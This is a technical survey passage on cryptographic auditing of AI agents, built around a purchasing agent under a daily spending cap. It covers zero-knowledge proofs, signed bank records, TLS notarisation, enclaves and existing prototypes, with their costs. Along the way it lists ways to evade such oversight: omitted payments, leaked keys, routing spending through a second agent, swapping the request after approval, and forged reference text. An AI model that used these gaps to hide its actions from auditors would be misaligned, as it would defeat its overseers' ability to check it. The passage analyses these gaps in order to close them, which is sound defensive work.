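Omission becomes harder if the agent has no means of paying anyone by itself. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, divide an agent system into parts with separate powers. The planner, which is the AI agent, only proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies each proposal and signs its decision. An effector holds the credentials and carries out what the gateway allowed, while a recorder seals a signed entry for each event. The paper then proves a lemma that reduces the completeness of the trace, its term for the log, to the question of who holds the credentials. The conditions are:

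- Within a declared boundary, only the effector's credentials can make a lasting change.
- Before each change, the effector sends an entry to the recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement.
- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Under these conditions, the recorder seals an entry for every change before the change takes effect. This is because a change needs the effector's credentials, the effector waits for the recorder's acknowledgement before acting, and nobody else can forge that acknowledgement. For example, the payment of 600 could not leave the account without first appearing in the log.

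The lemma does not imply that every logged payment went through, because each entry comes before its payment and the bank may still reject the payment. The log therefore needs a later entry for the outcome, or the agent will seem to have spent more than it did.

The weak point is a leaked credential, such as a bank key left in a forgotten script. Rhodes and Kang include this risk in their bound on an attacker's chance of success. They add ε_tc, the probability that an action escapes the trace, to the negligible chance of forging a signature or breaking a hash function. Stronger cryptography doesn't reduce ε_tc, because it depends on how well a firm protects its keys. The paper doesn't estimate its value.

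The prototype adds about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution, which is small compared with the time a bank transfer takes. The gateway's decision accounts for 1.1 milliseconds and sealing the record for 0.8. Rhodes and Kang injected 10,000 writes that skipped the gateway and 10,000 altered traces, and the validator rejected them all. But the validator examines the trace, so it can't reject a write that left no record there. A sixth payment made with a stolen key and never recorded would pass, so the paper assumes this doesn't happen.

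For the purchasing agent, it matters most who runs the gateway and the recorder. If the operator runs them, the client has to rely on the promise of a party it doesn't trust that the lemma's conditions hold. The client could run them itself, but it would then see every payment. A bank or payment provider is a better choice because it sees the payments anyway. Whoever runs them must by default refuse any payment without a valid proof because, as Gopalakrishna notes, no proof system constrains an endpoint that can still be reached without a proof.

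Rhodes and Kang's validator reads the whole trace. They list as open work a zero-knowledge version that would certify that an execution is valid without revealing it.

### Approved requests and executed requests

Suppose the agent proves, before acting, that a payment of 60 to Corey fits within the cap. The verifier accepts the proof, but the operator's software then sends the bank an order to pay 600. The proof was sound and the policy correct. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* formalises this gap between the request in the verified statement, q_auth, and the request the software carries out, q_exec. A valid proof does not imply that q_exec = q_auth.

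A circuit alone can't ensure that the payment matches the request that was checked. The prover evaluates the circuit when it makes the proof, before the payment happens, using a committed copy of the request it says it will execute. Adding constraints doesn't help, because any further input would also come from the prover before the payment. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, like when software checks a file and then opens it after somebody has swapped it.

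The paper says that closing the gap takes a source of trust that operates during execution, such as attested hardware or a verifiable receipt, but it leaves the design open. The simplest candidate is the party that executes the request. The public statement in the paper's model contains a hash of the request, covering the tool, the operation, the resource and the arguments. A bank that received the instruction to pay 600 could hash that instruction, see that the result differs from the hash in the proof, and refuse. Both sides would have to write requests in exactly the same form, because "600" and "600.00" have different hashes. The bank would also have to execute each approved request only once. The paper's verifier keeps a list of used request numbers, which prevents anyone from getting a second approval with an old proof but doesn't stop software from executing one approved request twice.

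If the bank signs a receipt after each payment, the operator can later prove in zero knowledge that the receipt matches the approved request. A circuit can easily make this comparison. The bank's signature provides the evidence of what happened.

### Making an omission show in someone else's books

A payment involves two parties, and the operator controls only its own records. *zkLedger*, by Narula, Vasquez and Virza, uses this fact in a ledger designed for banks that trade digital assets with one another. A bank cannot hide a transaction from an auditor, even though the auditor cannot see individual transactions.

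Every transfer is a row in a shared table, and every participant has a column. The payer fills in the whole row, with a negative amount for itself, the same positive amount for the payee, and zero for everyone else. If the operator and three suppliers used such a ledger, the six payments might look like this:

| Payment | Operator | Arden | Birch | Corey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
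| 2 | −75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | −300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | −40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −210 | 0 | 210 | 0 |
| 6 | −600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | −1,345 | 160 | 285 | 900 |

The real table contains Pedersen commitments instead of numbers, so nobody can tell a zero from a payment. The time and the type of asset are public. The payer chooses blinding values that add up to zero across the row, so anyone can add the commitments to check that the row's amounts also add up to zero. Range proofs show that the payer owned what it spent, and a proof that it knows its secret key shows that it agreed to the transfer.

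To audit the operator, the client adds all the commitments in the operator's column for that day. The sum is a commitment to −1,345, which the operator cannot open as −745. The operator also cannot choose which rows the client adds. It could omit the sixth payment from the ledger only by not paying Corey, because the ledger entry is the transfer itself.

There is one complication. The column also includes rows that other participants wrote, and the operator doesn't know their blinding values. A malicious participant could even withhold them on purpose to make the operator fail its audit. Each entry therefore comes with an audit token. If the operator's secret key is s and its public key is P = sH, the token for an entry with blinding value r is rP. Write T for the column's true total and R for the sum of its blinding values. The client can compute two sums:

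commitments: TG + RH

tokens: RP = sRH

The operator announces T, and the client subtracts TG from the sum of the commitments, which leaves RH. The operator then proves that multiplying by the same number, s, turns H into P and RH into the sum of the tokens. This proof uses s, so the operator never needs R. If the announced total were wrong by d, the client would be left with RH plus or minus dG, and multiplying that by s would not give the sum of the tokens. Every row also includes a proof that each token uses the same r as its commitment, so nobody can insert a useless token.

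Narula and colleagues tested a ledger of 100,000 transactions with four banks and a query about market concentration. The auditor got provably correct answers in under 10 milliseconds when both the banks and the auditor kept running totals of the columns. An auditor who had been offline and had to add up the columns from the beginning needed 3.5 seconds, without rechecking the proofs in each row. Both times are short enough for checking a daily spending cap.

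The table is harder to scale. Every row needs an entry for every participant, and every participant checks every row, so the total work grows with the square of the number of participants. The largest transactions in the tests had 20 columns, but the purchasing agent's client has approved 40 suppliers.

A column total also offsets money spent with money received. If Corey returned 500 to the operator on the same day, the total would be −845 and the agent would appear to have stayed within its cap. Narula and colleagues describe a method for such cases. The audited party makes a new commitment for each row and proves that it computed the new value correctly, and the auditor adds up the new commitments instead. Their prototype does not include this method.

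The client must trust the ledger not to leave out transactions, and the paper states this assumption. The larger obstacle for an ordinary purchasing agent is that its suppliers take bank transfers, which are not on such a ledger, so the other record of those payments is the bank's.

### Proving over data that the source has signed

If the bank signs a statement of the day's payments, the operator can prove in zero knowledge that it has a statement validly signed by the bank and that the payments in it total at most 1,000. The amounts then come from the bank instead of the operator's own log. Gopalakrishna describes two arrangements. In the one he prefers, the proving software runs next to the system of record, which signs the commitment, and the agent never sees the amount. In the other, the source sends the agent the value and a signature over the value and its blinding factor, and the agent's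 side makes the proof. This is less secure because the agent sees the value, but it doesn't require changes to the bank's system.

A signed bank statement for the whole day guards against both omitted payments and false values. If the bank signs only a receipt for each payment, an operator with six receipts can still leave one out. To prevent this, the bank would have to sign something that covers the whole set, such as a daily total, a count, or consecutive receipt numbers.

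#### Payment emails

Many organisations already sign data, though not for use in proofs. Mail servers attach a signature, called DKIM, to outgoing email. The signature covers selected headers and a hash of the message body, and anyone can check it with a public key that the sending domain publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. A bank's email confirming a payment of 300 to Corey is therefore a signed record of that payment.

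Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, built circuits that check such an email without revealing it. The circuit works as follows:

1. It hashes the headers and checks the signature against the domain's public key.
2. It finds the body hash in the signed headers.
3. It hashes the body and checks that the two hashes match.
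4. It matches the text against a pattern and picks out the parts the prover wants to disclose.

For a spending cap, an engineer would send the amount from step 4 to a range proof instead of disclosing it.

The pattern must specify exactly where the amount appears. If the bank's email quotes the payment reference, which the payer writes, the operator could enter "Amount: 60" as the reference for a payment of 600, and a loose pattern would match the wrong number. Londhe and colleagues warn about the same trick using text that imitates a header. Like *Reef*, their system uses ordinary software to find the match and the circuit only to check it.

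Checking an email takes far more computation than checking a cap. An email with up to 640 bytes of headers and 768 bytes of body needs about 960,000 constraints in one of the two versions, and most of the work is hashing. On a MacBook Pro, the version using Groth16, a proof system that needs keys generated once for each circuit, took 6.9 to 33 seconds to make a proof and 188 milliseconds to check it. The version using UltraHonk, which avoids that per-circuit step, took 3.8 to 15.1 seconds to make a proof and 1.7 to 5.8 seconds to check it. The paper's headline figures, 3.8 seconds for proving and about 200 milliseconds for checking, come from different versions.

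The client has to trust the bank's mail server, which can sign anything in the bank's name. This is a modest requirement because the bank keeps the books anyway. Getting the right public key is a bigger problem. DNS answers are often unsigned, so an attacker in the right place on the network could substitute a key. Domains also replace their keys every 6 to 24 months, so a client who wants to check last year's email needs a trustworthy record of last year's key. Londhe and colleagues suggest combining several sources of evidence for each key.

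Even with the right key, the operator can still hold back the sixth email.

#### Web sessions with the bank

The operator can also log in to its bank and download the whole day's transactions, but a saved copy of the session proves nothing to the client. The connection uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, which assures the operator that the data came from the bank but puts no verifiable signature on it (TLSNotary, 2025). Both ends of a session hold the same keys, so the operator could write a false bank response and encrypt it correctly.

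TLSNotary solves this by involving the verifier during the session. In its original mode, the operator and the client jointly perform the cryptographic steps of the operator's side of the connection. They use multi-party computation, a method for computing a joint result without sharing the inputs. Neither holds the full session keys, so the operator cannot forge a response. The bank sees a normal connection from the operator. Afterwards, the operator chooses which parts of the response to reveal.

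TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative, in which the client's computer relays the encrypted traffic between the operator and the bank and keeps a copy it cannot read. After the session, the operator proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret used to derive the session keys. The proof also decrypts the final messages of the opening handshake and checks that they fit those keys. The client then checks the authentication tag on every record the bank sent, which ties the data to the same session.

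Proxy mode also assumes that nobody can redirect the connection between the client and the bank to a fake server. The bank sees the client's network address and may block it if it belongs to a data centre. TLSNotary recommends the slower mode for high-stakes uses such as financial proofs, which would include a proof that an agent stayed under a spending cap.

In either mode, a verifier that colludes with the operator can vouch for a session that never took place. According to TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), the result is convincing only to those who trust the verifier. A client that takes part can rely on what it saw, but an auditor who arrives later has to trust the client or whichever third party acted as verifier.

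TLSNotary's software was close to general use by late 2026, and its first beta was released on 14 November. A January version, described in *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), took 14.9 seconds over a cable connection and 4.0 seconds over fibre in the original mode. Speed remains a problem for some users. Peer, a payment service, switched from TLS proofs to an enclave because that reduced the wait from about thirty seconds to less than one. Compatibility is also limited. In May 2026, the roadmap of PSE, which develops TLSNotary, listed support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused.

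Unlike an email, a web session can show the complete list of payments, but only if the operator asked the bank for the complete list. Many banking sites let users filter transactions by amount or show them a page at a time. An operator that requested only payments below 500 would get an authentic response that omits the payment of 600. The client therefore has to check the account, dates and any filters in the request, as well as the response itself.

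### Binding an enclave to the proof

An enclave is a protected area of a processor that can attest to other machines which program it is running. The attestation is a signed document containing a hash of the program, called a measurement. An operator could run a small program in an enclave that reads the payments from the bank, commits to them and makes the proof. The client would then know that a program it had approved had read the amounts, rather than the operator's own software.

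Sending an attestation along with a proof isn't enough, because the operator could combine a genuine attestation from one run with a proof about invented amounts. Gopalakrishna ties the two together in both directions. The enclave includes in its attestation the hash

SHA-384(C ‖ rule ‖ version ‖ nonce ‖ action)

where C is the commitment to the value and the nonce is a fresh random number from the verifier. This stops the operator from reusing the attestation with a different commitment or request. In the other direction, the proof's Fiat–Shamir challenge depends on a hash of the attestation document, so the proof fails if anyone presents it with another attestation or with none. The order of work has to be value, commitment, attestation, proof.

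The attestation and the proof must use the same nonce and expire together. Otherwise an operator could pair a fresh attestation with an old but still valid proof. The people who write the policy also sign the measurement of the approved program, so a compromised agent can't substitute its own program, just as it can't raise its own spending cap.

Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock attestation authority rather than a real enclave. Anyone can derive the mock's signing key, so it provides no security against a dishonest operator. The tests do show that the software accepts a proof and attestation that belong together and rejects them when one of the checks fails. They also exposed a problem in an early version. The enclave always attested, but the verifier expected an attestation only if someone had registered a measurement, so every proof failed when no measurement was registered.

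Using real hardware would not by itself ensure that the enclave reads true data. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no network connection of their own and reach the bank through the host computer, which may belong to the operator. Gopalakrishna proposes ending the encrypted connection to the bank inside the enclave, so that the host relays data it can neither read nor change, though it could still delay or block the connection. The information that identifies the genuine bank has to be part of the measured program, or the host could direct the enclave to a fake bank. The enclave should also receive the bank login only after it has proved what program it is running. Gopalakrishna specifies these requirements but has not yet tested them on hardware.

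### The second agent

An enclave can read only the bank account it can log in to, a signed statement covers only one account, and Rhodes and Kang's lemma covers only changes within a declared boundary. If the operator sends the sixth payment through another agent with an account at another bank, the client will still see a total of 745 even if all of these methods work correctly.

The client can deal with much of this by putting the funds in a single account opened for this purpose and having the bank refuse any payment that doesn't come through the gateway. A second agent could then spend the client's money only from that account, where the payment would count towards the cap. The operator could still pay Corey 600 from its own funds, but the client would see the claim when the operator asked to be reimbursed.

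This works for money because a bank can report what left an account. There may be no comparable outside record for a rule against sending customer data to outsiders. A copy of the data can leave through any connection the agent has, and the recipient has no reason to report it. For such rules, the log's completeness depends mainly on whether the agent can send data only through the gateway.

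## Systems proposed and built so far

Researchers and developers have published about ten designs that apply zero-knowledge proofs to the actions of AI agents. Most check a single action just before the agent carries it out, and few cover a whole day of actions, which the purchasing agent's client also wants to know about.

### One action at a time

*The Aegis Protocol*, from August 2025, has an agent prove that its next action complies with a policy without revealing the private data behind its decision to the verifier. In the paper's example, an analyst agent may log only data classified as "unclassified" or "internal". Engineers turn the policy into a circuit for Halo2, a proof system that doesn't need a trusted setup. A trusted setup is a one-time key generation, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used in it could forge proofs. Groth16, another proof system, needs one for every circuit,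 which is awkward when the agents' operators don't trust each other.

The evaluation contained no real proofs, however. It simulated a network of up to 1,000 agents and drew the time for each proof at random from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The paper set the curve's mean to 1.025 and its standard deviation to 0.145, to match published benchmarks. The simulation's reported median of 2.79 seconds and standard deviation of 0.41 seconds follow directly from these settings. A stability test varied the latency by 20% in each direction, and the median moved only to 2.71 and 2.88 seconds. If the proofs had taken 20% less or more time, the medians would have been about 2.23 and 3.34 seconds.

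The simulated attackers made 10,000 attempts at impersonation and 10,000 at breaking the policy, and none succeeded. They never changed their approach after a rejection, and the simulation contained no actual proofs to forge. The 0% success rate therefore reflects the simulation's assumption that invalid proofs fail, and is not evidence about the security of a working system.

Gopalakrishna's Proof Gateway, from August 2026, does run the cryptography. The trading agent from the earlier example must show a risk agent that its $7.35 million order is within the $10 million cap. The amount stays hidden from the risk agent, the gateway and anyone who reads the audit log.

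1. The risk agent asks for a proof, and the gateway looks up the rule in a registry. The people responsible for the policy have signed each rule. The gateway checks the signature every time it reads a rule, so it will notice if someone has altered the registry.
2. The gateway issues a nonce and a description of the request, which covers the rule and its version, the two agents and the order in question.
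3. A prover located next to the trading data fetches the amount, commits to it and makes the proof. The Fiat–Shamir challenge depends on the whole description, so the proof fails if anyone presents it for a different order, agent or version of the rule.
4. The gateway checks the proof, adds an entry to its log, and returns "allow" with a reference to that entry.

The nonce also stops an agent from stockpiling proofs. The common agent protocols have no place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna designed an attachment to carry it. The software supports two of these protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools, and Agent2Agent, which they use to message each other. It refuses any call that lacks a required proof.

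The proofs are Bulletproofs, a type of range proof that needs no trusted setup and grows by only 64 bytes when the number of bits in the range doubles. On one virtual processor, a proof for a 32-bit range was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check. Gopalakrishna also implemented the method used earlier for the spending cap, which has a separate proof for each bit, in about 300 lines of Python that an auditor can read. That version's proof was 28.3 kilobytes long and took 749 milliseconds to make and 766 to check.

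The Bulletproofs figures are for one range, but a cap requires two. Two separate proofs would total 1,216 bytes. A combined proof would be 672 bytes, according to the size formula for the library the gateway uses. Either way, making the proof should take about 12 milliseconds and checking it about 2. The paper's abstract gives the single-range figures for a cap, which understates the computing time by about half. Even the doubled time fits within the 10 to 50 milliseconds that Gopalakrishna allows for a tool call.

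Gopalakrishna ran eleven tests. The gateway accepted an honest proof and rejected proofs with a flipped bit or two swapped commitments. It also rejected valid proofs replayed with another nonce or another version of the rule. The registry refused an unsigned rule and one signed with the wrong key, and editing an old log entry broke the hash chain. Further tests sent complete requests over both agent protocols. These checks are useful because many failures in such systems come from the software around the proof. However, Gopalakrishna chose the attacks, so the tests don't show how well the gateway would resist an outside attacker.

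Each proof covers one order, so the trading agent could place three orders of $7.35 million, for a total of $22.05 million, and prove that each one is within the cap. Gopalakrishna's system doesn't check totals, but it could be extended to do so because the gateway records a Pedersen commitment for every order. A verifier could add up the day's commitments and ask for one more range proof on the sum, as the client did with the five payments.

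### A permit for a plan

In the prototype from *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, which a journal published in September 2026, an agent seeks approval for a plan, which may contain several actions. The gateway sees the agent's public identifier, a hash of the plan, a nonce and a timestamp. The plan itself stays hidden from the gateway, along with the agent's secret key and the attributes that entitle it to act, such as a clearance level. The prototype uses Groth16, with a circuit written in the language Circom, and its published relation has three conditions:

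- The agent knows the secret and the random number that hash to its identifier.
- The plan hashes to the published value under SHA-256.
- The attributes and the plan satisfy a policy built into the circuit.

The circuit has 531 constraints. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, making a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking one took 309. Both times include starting Node.js, the program that runs the proving software, so the check itself is probably much faster.

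A circuit of 531 constraints is far too small to compute SHA-256. The function runs for 64 rounds, and one step in each round uses 32 hidden bits to choose between pairs of other bits. Each choice multiplies hidden values, so this step alone needs about 2,000 constraints over all the rounds, and the whole function needs tens of thousands. So ordinary software almost certainly computes the plan's hash outside the circuit and passes in the result.

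The second condition ties the approval to a particular plan. If the circuit doesn't compute the hash, the proof doesn't link the published hash to the plan that the policy check examined. An agent could run the policy check on a payment of 60 to Corey and publish the hash of a plan to pay 600. The gateway would approve the second plan, although no circuit had checked it. The prototype could avoid this by hashing the plan in the circuit with Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, which it already uses for the agent's identifier. Hashing a short plan this way would add only a few hundred constraints.

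The attributes have a similar problem, because none of the three conditions connects them to the agent's identifier or to anyone who granted them. Unless the circuit contains a check that the paper leaves out, an agent could make up a clearance level that satisfies the policy. AGNTCon's *From Logs to Proofs* (2026), a set of draft conference slides, describes a similar circuit for roles and spending limits. It requires the proven fields to come from a credential backed by an accepted issuer, because a hash that the requester has just made up doesn't grant any authority.

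The paper also acknowledges that its prototype lacks two parts of the formal model, a policy identifier and a commitment to the circumstances of the request. The gateway's approval can't ensure that the software carries out the approved plan.

According to Gopalakrishna, Katkar and colleagues' NiyamAI has a separate AI model judge each tool call, and the call goes ahead only with a zk-SNARK showing that the judge ran correctly. This could cover rules that require judgement, which the circuits above can't express. But the proof hides the judge's parameters, not the data in the call, and the judge can be wrong even when it runs correctly.

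### Hiding the rule instead of the action

The purchasing agent's client knows the rules, and the operator wants to hide the payments. Sometimes the rules need to be hidden instead. For example, a card company doesn't publish its fraud rules because anyone who knew them could work around them.

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a way to apply secret rules to agents. An organisation publishes a hash of its rules. Before an agent acts, the organisation's software evaluates the action and proves that the rules matching the hash allow it. A program on the blockchain, called the guard, checks the proof before the action can go ahead. The action is public, like everything on the blockchain, but the organisation keeps the rules hidden from everyone, including the agent.

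Fatonie and colleagues require a fixed interpreter, a circuit that takes the rules as secret data and applies them to the action. When the rules change, the organisation only has to publish a new hash. If the rules were built into the circuit, as with the spending cap, every change would produce a new circuit and a new verification key, and every blockchain that used the standard would need a new verifier. This would be unworkable for rules that change weekly. Each proof requires more computation with the interpreter, because it must be able to handle any rule the organisation might write.

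The guard recomputes the commitment from the action it is about to carry out instead of relying on the agent's description, so an approval for a payment of 60 can't release 600. Each approval also includes an expiry time, a number that makes it valid only once, and the one address that may use it. If the approval weren't tied to an address, an observer could copy it from the public queue of pending transactions and use it first.

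Secret rules make it hard for an agent to contest a refusal, because it can't tell whether the rule was harsh or a fair rule was applied wrongly. The draft therefore leaves the hash of the rules unblinded, so the organisation can show its rules to an auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the value published at the time. Short rules need random padding, or outsiders could guess them. The auditor is important because an organisation whose only rule was "always allow" would also produce valid proofs.

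The draft comes with working code but gives no proving times. Its tests of the guard use a stand-in for the proof verifier. There is also a real circuit, which according to the draft enforces the commitment to the action, the single-use number and the named address. That list doesn't include a check that the secret rules match the published hash. Without this check, the organisation could apply any rules it liked.

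In August 2026 the developer junbeomlee proposed another Ethereum standard, *ERC-8366*, in which the agent makes the proof instead of the organisation that keeps the rules, as in ERC-8354. Nobody has to trust the agent. A contract on the blockchain holds the owner's money, and the owner registers a commitment to a maximum price. To pay a merchant, the agent must prove that the amount is within the maximum. The payee and the amount become public when the payment goes through, but the maximum stays hidden, which helps in a negotiation because a merchant who knew it could charge exactly that much. The proof can also show that the price matches a quote the merchant signed.

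The contract that holds the money checks the proof, so an agent can't bypass the check. Each registered policy allows exactly one payment, so a compromised agent can misuse only the payments the owner has already authorized. The draft leaves out budgets that cover several payments. Such a budget needs a running total, but the function that checks the proof can't store anything on the payment route the draft describes. The owner of the purchasing agent could therefore cap each payment but not the day's spending.

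### A whole session at once

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) presents zk-MCP, which makes a single proof after two agents finish a session over MCP. The agents see each other's messages in full, but an outside audit service receives only the number of messages of each type and a hash of each message. These hashes could help someone guess a short message.

The circuit is written in Circom and has a fixed number of slots for messages, each of up to 64 bytes. It handles every message in the same way:

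1. It checks that the message has the form `{"type": "X"}` and that any unused bytes are zero.
2. It copies out the type, X, and pads it with zeros to 20 bytes.
3. It compares the type with eight known types. Each comparison gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the eight results must add up to exactly 1.
4. It adds the eight results to eight running counts.
5. It hashes the message and its length with Poseidon.

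The final counts and the hashes are public. For a session with five queries, two payments and one cancellation, the audit service would receive the counts 5, 2 and 1, followed by five zeros. It could then apply a rule such as "at most two payments" itself, but it could not check a spending cap or a list of suppliers, because the message format has no field for an amount or a payee. Real tool calls include arguments, so the agent would have to remove everything except the type of each call before the circuit could accept it.

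Every slot must match exactly one type, so no slot can be empty. A session of five messages doesn't fit a circuit with eight slots unless the designer reserves one of the types for padding. The circuit described earlier for a day's log avoids this by marking unused slots as empty.

The paper also announces two proofs that are more ambitious. One would show how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) an agent had used, and the other would show that a response was authentic and corresponded to the request. The published circuit does neither, since it only counts message types. To prove the number of tokens, it would have to split the text into tokens or check a usage record signed by the provider. Proving that a particular model produced a response is much harder. Gopalakrishna cites a time of about 15 minutes for such a proof with a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small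 by current standards.

Jing and Qi's main performance figure is an overhead of 4.14%, but the paper defines it inconsistently. It is described in one place as the share of total time spent on verification, and elsewhere as an upper limit on the overhead of making proofs or on the slowdown in communication. The first definition is the most specific, so the figure probably leaves out the work of making the proof, which happens after the session. This work doesn't delay messages, but the operator still has to do it. The measurements come from eight-message sessions with three language models. In separate tests with up to 512 messages, proving time grew faster than the number of messages, while verification time stayed about the same.

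Even the accuracy of the counts depends on the agent's own records. After the session ends, the agent chooses which messages to put into the circuit, so it could leave one out. The other agent has its own copy of every message and could detect an omission by comparing hashes, but the protocol doesn't include this check.

dvelton, in *AgentProof*, a small proof of concept on the code-sharing site GitHub, comes closest to what the purchasing agent's client needs. The circuit takes both the policy and the complete session log as secret inputs. It has three public outputs: a commitment to the policy, the Merkle root of the log, and a result that states whether the log complied. The policy can restrict which tools the agent uses, which data it reads and the order in which it acts. Anyone can try this in a web browser by editing a policy, building a log and making a Groth16 proof.

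The result is an output, so a verifier has to check both that the proof is valid and that the result is "compliant". Otherwise it might accept a valid proof that the agent broke the rules. A client that wrote the policy can also compute the policy's commitment and compare it with the one given with the proof, but a verifier that has never seen the policy can't.

According to dvelton, the proof shows that the log is unmodified. As with any committed log, this depends on the verifier having received the root early enough, and it doesn't cover actions that the agent never logged. AgentProof also doesn't prove that the agent consulted the policy while it worked, though this may not matter to a client who cares only about what the agent did. The trusted setup is a greater obstacle to real use. dvelton describes it as a test version that isn't secure for production, so the proofs aren't reliable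 enough to use in a dispute. The project doesn't report proving times.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also covers a whole session, but it proves which program ran rather than whether the program's actions followed a rule. It addresses the threat of a thief who steals an agent's signing key, runs different software and signs the results. The design treats the program itself as the agent's identity and registers a hash of it on a blockchain. The agent then uses a zkVM, a proof system that can prove an ordinary program ran correctly without anyone writing a circuit by hand.

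The session produces a chain of proofs. The first shows that the face in front of the camera matches the registered owner's, without revealing either image's measurements. The second shows that the agent's configuration matches the hash on the blockchain. The agent then makes a proof for each turn of the conversation. As in *Reef*, every proof also verifies the one before it, which here fixes the order of the turns.

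On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the configuration check 31 seconds, and each of three turns between 38 and 40 seconds. The whole session took about 162 seconds to prove, although the programs themselves ran for less than a tenth of a second in total. Checking the last proof took 93 milliseconds. That proof was 1,236 kilobytes, and each turn added about 250 kilobytes, so long sessions would produce very large proofs.

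The verifier checks the agent's permissions separately, and not in zero knowledge, by reading a credential that the owner has signed and comparing it with the task. In principle, the owner could write the program to enforce the spending cap. A proof that this program ran would then imply that it had applied the cap. But the verifier would need to know what the program does, which a hash doesn't reveal, so someone would have to inspect the code and vouch for it.

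*The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, from the company o1Labs, proposes something similar for a checkpoint that every action must pass through. Its example is a fund whose trading agent must stay within limits set by an investor. The investor wants to know that the agent did so all quarter, but the fund won't show its positions because they would reveal its strategy. The checkpoint proves that it checked each action and let through only those that complied. These proofs combine into a single receipt for the whole workflow, including work that the agent delegated to other agents. This would suit the purchasing agent well, but o1Labs gives no measurements and describes no finished system.

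### How the designs compare

There appears to be no public record of real users relying on any of these systems. The Proof Gateway ran on a local test cluster, and AgentProof offers a demonstration. ERC-8366 is still a draft standard, though it would work with a digital currency already in use.

| Design | What is hidden, and from whom | When the proof is made | What it proves | What the developers measured |
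|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | the agent's private data, from the verifier | before each action | the action fits the policy | nothing real; proof times are simulated |
| zk-MCP | messages, from an audit service | after a session | the number of messages of each type | 4.14% overhead, probably for verification only |
| Binding Agent ID | face data and configuration, from the verifier | during a session | the registered program ran, in order, for its owner | 15 to 40 seconds per step; up to 93 ms to check |
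| Proof Gateway | an amount, from the requesting agent and the gateway | before each action | the amount is within a cap | 6.2 ms to make and 1.0 ms to check, for one of two ranges |
| Authorization prototype | the plan and attributes, from the gateway | before a plan | the plan fits the policy, if the circuit links it to its hash | 352 ms to make and 309 ms to check, including start-up |
| ERC-8354 | the rules, from everyone but their owner | before each action | the secret rules allow the action | no times |
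| ERC-8366 | the maximum price, from the merchant and the public | before each payment | the payment is within the maximum | no times |
| AgentProof | the policy and the log, from the verifier | after a session | the whole log fits the policy | no times |

AgentProof is the only one of these eight designs that proves a whole private log follows a rule, but its test-only setup makes it unsuitable for real use. zk-MCP proves counts over a whole session and leaves the audit service to apply the rule. Binding Agent ID proves that the same program ran throughout, which doesn't show that spending stayed within a limit unless the program enforces one. The other five deal with a single action or plan.

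None of the eight has demonstrated a proof of a daily total, even though a daily cap is among the simplest rules a client could want. AgentProof's description covers tools, data and sequences of actions, but not sums. The missing part is the circuit described earlier, which selects the day's payments from a committed log and adds them up. That circuit needs only standard techniques, so the main question is how much computation it would take for a log of realistic length.

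## What the proofs cost

A circuit for the daily cap must add up the payments and also recompute the commitment from the log entries. Otherwise the operator could give it entries that aren't in the log. Recomputing the commitment usually takes most of the computation, so the total depends mainly on the number of entries, the bytes hashed per entry and the signatures checked inside the circuit, and only slightly on the rule itself.

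### Counting constraints

The counts below are estimates based on each algorithm's steps. They assume rank-one constraints over a field of about 254 bits, which is common with Groth16. Real circuits vary, but the differences between the operations are much larger than the estimation errors.

A 32-bit range check takes 33 constraints, one for each bit and one to recombine the bits into the number. The purchasing agent's rule takes about 150 constraints per entry, covering two timestamp comparisons, a test of the action type, a range check on the amount and the product over forty approved suppliers.

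SHA-256 needs far more constraints because it works on single bits, each of which is a separate variable in the circuit. Hashing a 64-byte block takes 64 rounds of about 300 constraints each: 32 to choose between bits, 64 to take majority votes among them, 128 for exclusive-or operations and about 70 for additions. Expanding the block into the words used in the rounds takes about 8,000 more, for a total of about 27,000 per block. This is consistent with the payment-email circuit described earlier, where hashing 1,408 bytes would take about 600,000 of the 960,000 constraints.

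The Poseidon hash function works directly on field elements. In a common configuration, it mixes three elements at a time and raises elements to the fifth power 81 times. Each fifth power takes three constraints, so one call takes 243. A call absorbs two elements, or 62 bytes. This is almost as much data as a SHA-256 block holds, and hashing it takes about a hundredth of the constraints.

Comparing two long texts in a circuit can take far fewer constraints than hashing one of them. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes checking an agent by running its model again on the recorded input and proving that the two outputs largely match. The comparison takes 19,238 constraints for outputs of about 1,000 characters and about 73,000 for outputs of 4,000. Hashing one 1,000-character text with SHA-256 would take about 430,000.

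The number of constraints needed to check a signature depends on its elliptic curve. Some EdDSA signatures use a curve whose coordinates are elements of the circuit's own field, and checking one takes roughly 4,500 constraints. ECDSA signatures, and EdDSA signatures on the widely used curve Ed25519, rely on arithmetic modulo a different prime, which the circuit has to emulate by splitting each number into pieces. An ECDSA check involves about 5,000 multiplications modulo that prime, at perhaps 200 constraints each, so a straightforward circuit needs around a million constraints, though newer techniques need fewer.

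### A log of 10,000 entries

Suppose the purchasing agent's log has 10,000 entries, each with 256 bytes of data, including the blinding value, plus the 32-byte hash of the previous entry. SHA-256 adds at least nine bytes of padding, bringing each entry to at least 297 bytes, which fill five blocks, so hashing the whole log takes 50,000 blocks. A Merkle tree built by the rule for website certificates would take about 20,000 more, because hashing each pair of hashes takes two blocks. With Poseidon, an entry and the previous hash fit in ten field elements, and hashing the log takes 50,000 calls, or five per entry.

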